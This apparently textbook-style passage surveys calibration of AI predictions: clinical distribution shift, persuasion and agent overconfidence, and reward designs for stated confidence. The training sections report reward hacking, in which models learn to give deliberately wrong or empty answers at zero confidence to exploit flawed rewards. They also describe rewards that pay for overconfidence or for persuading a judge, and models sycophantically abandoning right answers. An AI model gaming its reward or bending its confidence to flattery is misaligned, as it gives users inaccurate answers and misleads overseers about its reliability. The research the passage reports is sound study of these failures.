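Calibration can also get worse after training, even if nobody changes the system. A system's stated probabilities match how often events happen only on cases like those it learned from. If the cases change and the system's confidence stays the same, its probabilities become wrong.

### A change in the base rate

Suppose a program scores patients for a disease, and its developers tested it on a sample in which half the patients were ill. The program gave a score of 0.8 to 40% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, that is 200 ill and 50 healthy people, so the score was calibrated, because 80% of the patients who received it were ill.

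A clinic then uses the program on a group of patients, only one in ten of whom is ill. Among 1,000 patients, 40 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones get a score of 0.8. Of these 130 people, 40 are ill, so the same score now means a 31% probability of illness.

Bayes' rule gives this result directly in terms of odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

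The old odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The base-rate odds were 1 in the developers' sample and are 1/9 at the clinic, so the new odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) give an equivalent formula in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They note that developers often deliberately train medical models on samples in which outcomes are more evenly balanced than they will be in use, so this mismatch is common.

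The correction works only if someone knows the new base rate. It also assumes that the disease looks the same in both places, so that 40% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones still get a score of 0.8. That assumption is reasonable when a disease becomes more common, as in the outbreak example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021). It fails if the clinic's patients come in at an earlier stage, with milder symptoms and lower scores.

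AUROC doesn't reveal the problem. It measures how often an ill patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The program in the example has the same AUROC at the clinic as in the developers' sample.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicted which patients with Kawasaki disease would develop large swellings in the arteries of the heart. These swellings developed in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. The researchers corrected the model by adding one constant to the log odds of every prediction, which multiplies all the odds by the same number. If only the base rate differed between the cities, that number would be about 4.4, and a patient with a 10% risk in Suzhou would have a 33% risk in Fuzhou.

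### Changes in the inputs and in what they mean

Sometimes the inputs change while the probability of the outcome for any given input stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this covariate shift and points out that it can harm a real model, although it would not harm a perfect one. Suppose a model ignores age and states a 70% risk for every patient, when the true risk is 60% for younger patients and 80% for older ones. The model is calibrated for a group with equal numbers of each. At a clinic where the risk for each age group is the same but 90% of patients are young, the model still states 70%, while the event happens to only 62% of patients.

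The relation between input and outcome can also change, which researchers call concept shift. A well-known example is the logistic EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. In the ten years to March 2011, deaths in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8% of operations, but the formula's average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% as the average age of patients rose. By the end, it predicted nearly three deaths for every one that occurred, although its AUROC was still good. Surgery had become safer, so the same patient characteristics now meant a lower risk. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* likewise attributes the formula's becoming outdated to rapid improvements in patients' outcomes.

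Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. Kopanitsa measured calibration with the calibration slope, which is the slope of a line fitted to predict the log odds of the outcome from the system's predicted log odds. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the system's predictions are too extreme.

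| System | Slope before use | First 6 months | Later | AUROC before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C: diagnosis | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

System A's slope of 0.71 means that when it gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differ only about fivefold. In Systems A and B, calibration was clearly worse within six months, while AUROC had hardly changed. System D lost more of its discrimination.

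The patients had changed little. The slopes fell mainly when more of the systems' inputs were missing or late, such as laboratory results that arrived after the system had made its prediction. These are correlations from one organisation, and outsiders can't check them because the systems are anonymous. But good discrimination with poor calibration also appears when a model is used on new patients. A thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* had an AUROC of nearly 0.90 on patients from another area, but its calibration slope was 0.304, and 61 events happened for every 100 it predicted.

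### Language models on unfamiliar questions

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues showed that neural networks for classifying images became less well calibrated as the test photographs were distorted more severely.

A change in difficulty alone can disturb a language model's calibration. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen reasoning model on mathematics with rewards for correct answers and measured its confidence with a probe. On fairly easy problems, the model got 89% right and was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.203. On problems from a hard 2025 competition, it got 37% right and was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.195. These figures imply an average confidence of about 69% on the easy problems and 57% on the hard ones. Accuracy fell by 52 points but confidence fell by only 12, much as in the hard-easy effect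 in people.

The evidence is mixed on whether models stay calibrated on subjects outside their training. The models that Yax and colleagues trained could predict their own accuracy only on questions similar to their training data. Wang and colleagues trained a model only on mathematical problems, with an added reward for separating good reasoning from bad, and it was better calibrated on code, science and logic questions than models trained by other methods. It may still have been less well calibrated on those subjects than on mathematics.

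### How conversation changes confidence

In a conversation, every message becomes part of the model's input, so what the user says can change both the model's answer and its confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three models factual questions and then replied with a message that tried to talk them out of their answers. They drew these messages at random from a set that used various persuasive strategies. On trivia questions, ECE rose for all three models:

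| Model | Token probability, before | After | Verbalized confidence, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.417 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 | 0.334 | 0.436 | 0.582 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.264 | 0.309 |

The Llama model switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than from wrong to right, and it became more overconfident. On average, 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose still included a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. These are small models from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

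It can be reasonable to become less confident when someone disagrees. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and its user objects to 60% of wrong answers but only 30% of right ones. An objection should then halve the model's odds of being right from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers its confidence to 67%. If the user objects equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection is not evidence either way, and the model should stay at 80%. Zhang and colleagues sent their messages after both right and wrong answers, so the messages should not have made the models more willing to abandon right answers.

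The same reasoning applies to flattery and to repeated questions. Praise for the model's intelligence is not evidence about whether its answer is right. "Are you sure?" is evidence of a mistake if the user asks only when something looks wrong, but not if she asks every time, and the model usually can't tell which she does. Even without pressure, asking again can change the model's stated confidence, as Meyer and colleagues found when they reworded their request for a confidence score.

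Sycophancy probably makes models more vulnerable to this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that RLHF can increase sycophancy, so that a model's confidence follows the user's beliefs instead of the chance that its answer is right. The averages in Zhang and colleagues' experiment combine different kinds of persuasion, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage comes from flattery and how much from argument.

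### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each step. If an agent estimates p at 99%, the implied chance of completing a 50-step task is 61%. If p is actually 97%, the chance is 22%, so overestimating success at each step by 2 percentage points means overestimating success at the whole task by 39.

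In real tasks, an agent can often go back and repair a mistake, but only if it notices it. If this agent noticed and repaired half its errors, it would complete 47% of the tasks.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small Qwen agent at every step of simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping how likely it was to complete the task. Before any special training, its answers had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, at best barely better than chance. A simple formula based only on the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, presumably because long attempts usually fail. An agent's confidence could therefore seem informative just because it falls over time, even if it reflects nothing else about how the attempt is going.

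*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were also poor judges of their own work. Three models, all since superseded, attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after examining the finished code.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
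|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the agents tell successes from failures. It may have made them worse at it, though with 100 tasks none of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from how hard the problem is. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task required a setting it couldn't look up. After seeing neat code, it gave 82%, but the code failed.

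Agents that examined unfinished attempts became less confident as the work went on, but this loss of confidence did not indicate which attempts would fail. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% to 17%. It fell by 46 points on attempts that later succeeded and by 38 on those that failed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend for Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked through programming tasks. Each model rated its own progress after every action, and the tasks were easier than those in the other study. A reviewer may doubt the work more readily than the agent doing it, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

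Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure within a conversation. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, and immediately told it the result of each job it accepted. Even with this feedback, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time. Some, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to turn down more jobs and earned more, although they became little or no better at telling which jobs they could do. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high.

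### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A prediction can also become wrong because people act on it. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that this could happen to T-MACS, a formula that helps emergency doctors diagnose heart problems early. Adopting the formula can itself worsen its performance, because using it changes which patients doctors see and how those patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes.

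Suppose some hospital patients each have a 40% risk of getting worse without extra care, and extra care would halve that risk. The staff give extra care to anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. If a program predicts 30% or more for these patients, they get extra care and only 20% of them get worse. If it predicts less than 30%, they get no extra care and 40% get worse. The staff unintentionally behave like the adversary in Oakes's proof, so no single prediction for these patients is calibrated.

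A calibrated number does exist if the staff respond gradually. Suppose a predicted risk of f leads to enough extra care to reduce the real risk by a fraction f/2. The prediction is then correct when

f = 0.4 × (1 − f/2),

which gives f = 33%. But the staff would probably find the original 40% more useful, because they need to know what will happen if they do nothing. Retraining the program on the hospital's records can make matters worse. If the records show that only 20% of these patients got worse, the program may learn to call them low-risk, and they will stop getting the care that kept them well.

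A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Kopanitsa's System A predicted whether a patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours, and ward staff reviewed a list of the patients with the highest scores. Since moving a patient is a decision, a high score could have made the move more likely even if the patient's condition had not changed.

### What users believe

Even if a system's internal confidence is well calibrated, its users may trust it too much, because they mostly judge an answer by how it is written. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that people are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant.

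Steyvers and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people models' answers with explanations, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Their judgements also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both problems shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' confidence, so the models had some of the information that their default explanations left out.

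People who use AI can also misjudge their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test with ChatGPT's help. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so the study can't show how much of the overestimation the AI caused.

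A 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR is stronger evidence on this point, though it measured speed rather than accuracy. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time. It is harder to blame the tools for the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed, because they had just done the work themselves.

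## Training language models to state accurate confidence

The simplest form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards right answers and ignores the model's stated confidence. Several research groups have therefore tried rewards that also depend on that confidence. This is harder than scoring a weather forecaster, because a forecaster can't control the weather, whereas a model chooses both its answer and its confidence. If the reward puts too much weight on calibration, the model can get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

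### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that avoids this problem. They call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model works through a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

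reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second is the Brier penalty. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast, so

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

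For any answer, the model maximises its expected reward by stating q = p, which makes that reward p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. When q = p, the expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.25 for one with a 50% chance, and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong.

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states its true probability of being correct, p, has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when its answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this penalty, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but never correct.

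### How a logarithmic reward can favour wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, so it might seem just as suitable. The reward would then be 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, RLCR | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
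| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

An answer that is certain to be wrong earns exactly 0 if the model states 0% confidence in it. Under the logarithmic reward, this is more than an honest answer earns on average if it has less than about a 65% chance of being right. If the model's best answer to a hard question has a 50% chance, the model can therefore score higher by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

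*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which rewards have this loophole. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the reward is proper, the model does best by stating c = p, where p is the probability that its answer is right, and its expected reward then changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). So as long as f(c) is never below g(c), an answer that is more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward. The difference f(c) − g(c) is smallest at zero confidence, so it's enough to check that f(0) is at least as large as g(0).

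RLCR only just passes this test, because both values are 0. If we double the weight of the Brier penalty, f(0) drops to −1, and a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct. The logarithmic reward fails at any weight if the model can state a confidence of 0, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. It passes only if its weight is small enough and the model can't state a confidence very close to 0.

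Models don't always learn to exploit the loophole. Damani and colleagues first tried the logarithmic reward on an artificial task in which a model had to predict a random draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model could also give an invalid answer at zero confidence, and it learned to do so almost every time. But when they used the same reward to train a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, accuracy was only 2.6 percentage points lower than with RLCR.

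Tan and colleagues found clearer damage with a smaller Qwen model of 3 billion parameters. They tested it on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them, and on DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The table shows the share of right answers:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easiest group |
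|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with double the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave 16% fewer right answers to the easy HotpotQA questions and 54% fewer to the hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because a deliberate error increases the expected reward only when the model's best answer is unlikely to be right. On another mathematics collection, the same reward did almost no harm. The reward can reinforce deliberate errors only after the model happens to produce such errors during training, and nobody has worked out when that will happen.

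Rewards without the loophole can still differ in which mistakes they penalise most. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives c, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.039, while stating 70% lowers it by only 0.019. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.01. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that penalised overstatement more heavily tended to produce less overconfident models. A developer might want such a reward for medical advice, where false certainty is especially dangerous.

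### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with a separate classifier of the same size as the model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. They tested each method on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions about trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

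| Method | HotpotQA: correct | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar sets: correct | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The RLVR model's confidence was no better than chance for finding errors, as measured by AUROC. RLCR also did best on the unfamiliar questions, but its ECE was still 0.21. Results on a single test can also be misleading. The RLVR model looked well calibrated on the common-sense questions only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything and happened to get about 90% right.

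In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same base model on 15,000 mathematics problems. ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR, while accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%). The separate classifier had the same ECE as RLCR and a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67), so RLCR's main advantage here was that it needed only one model.

RLCR differs from RLVR both in its reward and in asking the model to analyse its doubts, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

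### Rewarding only the stated confidence

Another way to close the loophole is to prevent the calibration reward from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's answer as fixed. The model then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training applies the reward only to the tokens of that number. Although the reward is purely logarithmic, the model therefore can't exploit it by answering badly.

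The researchers also treated any confidence below 0.1% as 0.1%, and any above 99.9% as 99.9%, to avoid infinite penalties. This alone wouldn't have removed the loophole, because a right answer stated at zero confidence would still have earned −6.9, while a wrong one would have earned about 0.

Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on trivia questions lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe of the model's activations had a similar ECE but a lower AUROC (0.817). The benefit carried over only partly to other subjects. ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical examination questions but stayed at about 0.29 on common-sense questions. AUROC improved on both.

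This kind of training can't improve the answers, so developers need a separate stage for that. Damani and colleagues tested this sequence by training only the analysis and confidence of their finished RLVR model with the Brier penalty. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.08, not far from RLCR's 0.03, but its AUROC was only 0.53, compared with RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that an RLVR-trained model may be a poor starting point because its outputs vary less. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got a much higher AUROC from a model that had also been through post-training, so this can't be a general rule.

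### Rewards with a risk threshold

The scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed for grading tests can also be used as a training reward. Given a stated confidence threshold t, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters this way, choosing a random threshold for each mathematics problem and stating it in the prompt. The model failed to learn the rule. It declined about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined some problems even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that the changing thresholds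 added to training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, since a wrong answer loses 99 points at a threshold of 99%.

They had more success when the model stated a confidence c and a simple rule then decided whether to show its answer. The rule shows the answer at every threshold below c and replaces it with "I don't know" at every threshold above c. To keep the penalties bounded, we can multiply each reward by 2(1 − t), which doesn't change whether answering pays at a given threshold. A right answer then earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one −2t. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average rewards are

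right: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model to abstain correctly at every threshold, and a user can choose a threshold without retraining it. A fixed reward for "I don't know" teaches the model much less. When Damani and colleagues set that reward at 0.5, the model learned only whether its chance of being right was above or below one half, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31.

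On 100 very hard mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.786 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It was also slightly more accurate (39.5% compared with 36.1%). GPT-5, since superseded, got 68.0% right but had an AUROC of only 0.706. A small model can therefore be better than a much stronger one at recognising its own errors, although their AUROCs are hard to compare because the two models fail on different problems.

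Wu and colleagues also tested the model on obscure factual questions and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The model learned to rank its answers better in this unfamiliar subject, with its AUROC rising from 0.561 to 0.704. But it still vastly overestimated how many were right. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error, by a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.459.

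### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

The mathematics of RLCR shows that the best possible model would be both accurate and calibrated, but not that training will produce such a model. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that when a model is overconfident, training it for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration.

They assume that the model is overconfident and that it is usually more confident in its right outputs than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right outputs more frequent, which raises the model's average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. They prove that under these assumptions the gradients, the directions of fastest improvement for the two goals, point partly against each other.

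The proof is less damaging than it sounds, because it assumes the model's accuracy is fixed when working out the direction that improves calibration. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for its right answers and 80% for its wrong ones, and is right half the time. Its average confidence is 85%, so it is overconfident by 35 points. If training raises its accuracy to 60%, its average confidence rises to 86%, consistent with the proof, but its calibration improves because its overconfidence falls to 26 points.

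The experiments are a better reason for concern. Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. On the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the RLCR model got 32.8% right, compared with 40.0% for a model trained only for correctness. It was also 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate on three programming tests. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the RLCR model was more accurate on three of the other four mathematics tests. Its average over all five was 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for the model trained only for correctness.

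Those figures are for models that had to state their confidence. The model trained only for correctness averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to, so some of the apparent drop in performance from calibration may come from asking for a confidence score.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, uses the correctness reward to train only the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward to train only the confidence. Unlike Rewarding Doubt, it trains both at the same time. Its accuracy averaged 60.8% on the five tests, with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation of rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

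DCPO's calibration reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines whether the answer is right with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. Tan and colleagues object that this reward isn't a proper score. Suppose 70% of a model's attempts at a question are right, the model can't tell which, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. Stating 70% brings an average penalty of 0.21, but stating 85% brings only 0.15, so overconfidence gets a higher reward. If the reward used squared differences instead, the model would do best by stating 70%, the average of the targets.

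Tan and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding accurate confidence doesn't generally conflict with rewarding correct answers. Most of the rewards under which a model can't gain by answering wrongly left accuracy within two or three points of correctness-only training. The one large exception was the reward that punishes overstated confidence most heavily, which reduced accuracy on the easiest DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. Training can therefore fail even when the reward gives the model no reason to answer wrongly. Separating the two rewards seems a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't show that it is necessary.

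### Models that rarely state low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes, and most models almost never state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of mathematics problems from three open models. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its answers, and the models also stated high confidence in their wrong answers.

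This slows learning because the training signal for each possible number is proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose the right confidence for a question is 40%, and the model can say either 40% or 95%. If it says 40% half the time, the push towards 40% is about 25 times as strong as if it said 40% once in a hundred attempts.

When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The model had mostly switched from one habitual confidence level to another, without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This habit may also explain why RLCR was less successful for Damani and colleagues, whose Qwen model of the same generation and size still had an ECE of 0.23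 on HotpotQA after training.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a short stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between its correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the 50 that are right. They choose equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model practises stating low and middling confidence as often as high. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from the right answers, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that this stage improved calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed about the same.

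But supervised preparation can have side effects. Damani and colleagues tried a different version for mathematics, using 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model. Calibration improved, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

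### Longer answers, open questions and larger models

Most of these experiments used questions with one short answer. A long answer can be partly right, and readers can't tell from a single confidence number which parts to doubt. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to every step of a mathematical solution. Because they could automatically check only the final answer, they had to combine the steps' confidences into one number for the reward.

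Training a model on the product of its confidences in each step of a solution works badly. If a wrong solution has ten steps and the model states 80% for each, the product is 11%, which is suitably low for the whole solution but doesn't identify the faulty step. If the lowest step confidence is used instead, the model has to give at least one step a low number for the whole solution to get one. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, training on the lowest confidence gave an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for the product and 0.617 before training.

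Other researchers have trained models to give a confidence for each part of an answer that can be checked separately. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model to answer questions with a list and give a confidence for each item, and its ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082. Tan and colleagues describe a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, in which the model adds a confidence to each sentence and that confidence is rewarded according to whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct.

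Training with a proper score teaches a model to predict whatever label it receives, so when a judge supplies the labels, the model learns to predict the judge's verdict. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and also 30% of the wrong ones. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the model gets the best expected score by stating 72%, the chance that the judge accepts it. If the judge also favours confident wording, as the reward models in Leng and colleagues' study did, the model could learn to write more persuasively and then correctly predict that the judge will accept its answers. For many of the questions people ask, such as whether an essay is good or which job to take, someone's opinion may be the best label available.

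Even some factual questions don't have an obvious target. Tan and colleagues point out that when a question lacks necessary information, a model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with confidence near 0. Both responses are calibrated, and researchers haven't settled which to reward.

The experiments described here trained models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well these methods work on the largest models. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results at larger sizes but lacked the computing power to check. More capable models may have better confidence signals to learn from, but they may also be better at finding loopholes in the reward. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone is especially likely to teach larger models to give wrong answers on purpose.

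## Correcting and monitoring confidence without retraining

Most organisations that use an AI system can't retrain it, but they can correct the confidence it reports. They mark some of its answers right or wrong to form a calibration set, then use this set to fit a formula that brings the reported confidence closer to the observed share of right answers.

### Temperature scaling

A network that chooses among several options first computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. It then turns the scores z into probabilities:

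pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The number T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Temperature scaling means choosing a different T after training. If the raw scores are 3, 1 and 0, the first option has a probability of 84% at temperature 1 and 63% at temperature 2:

| Temperature | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
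| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 32.0% | 28.9% |

Dividing all the scores by any positive temperature T doesn't change their order, so the model gives the same answers as before, with the same accuracy. Users who can see only the probabilities can make the same adjustment by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

The usual choice of T gives the best average logarithmic score on the calibration set, meaning the lowest average penalty. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at this temperature, the model's average penalty equals its expected penalty, which is the average it would receive if its probabilities were correct. For example, a model that states 90% on every yes-or-no question has an expected penalty of 0.33. If it is right only 70% of the time, its actual average penalty is 0.76. Raising the temperature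 until it states 70% makes the expected and actual penalties both 0.61.

Most networks were already trained on the same score, but with millions of weights they can fit the quirks of their training data. Fitting a temperature probably still helps because it is a single number fitted to new data, which leaves little room for overfitting. A small calibration set can still produce a bad temperature. If the model happens to get every answer in the set right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which gives every answer full confidence. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 to prevent this.

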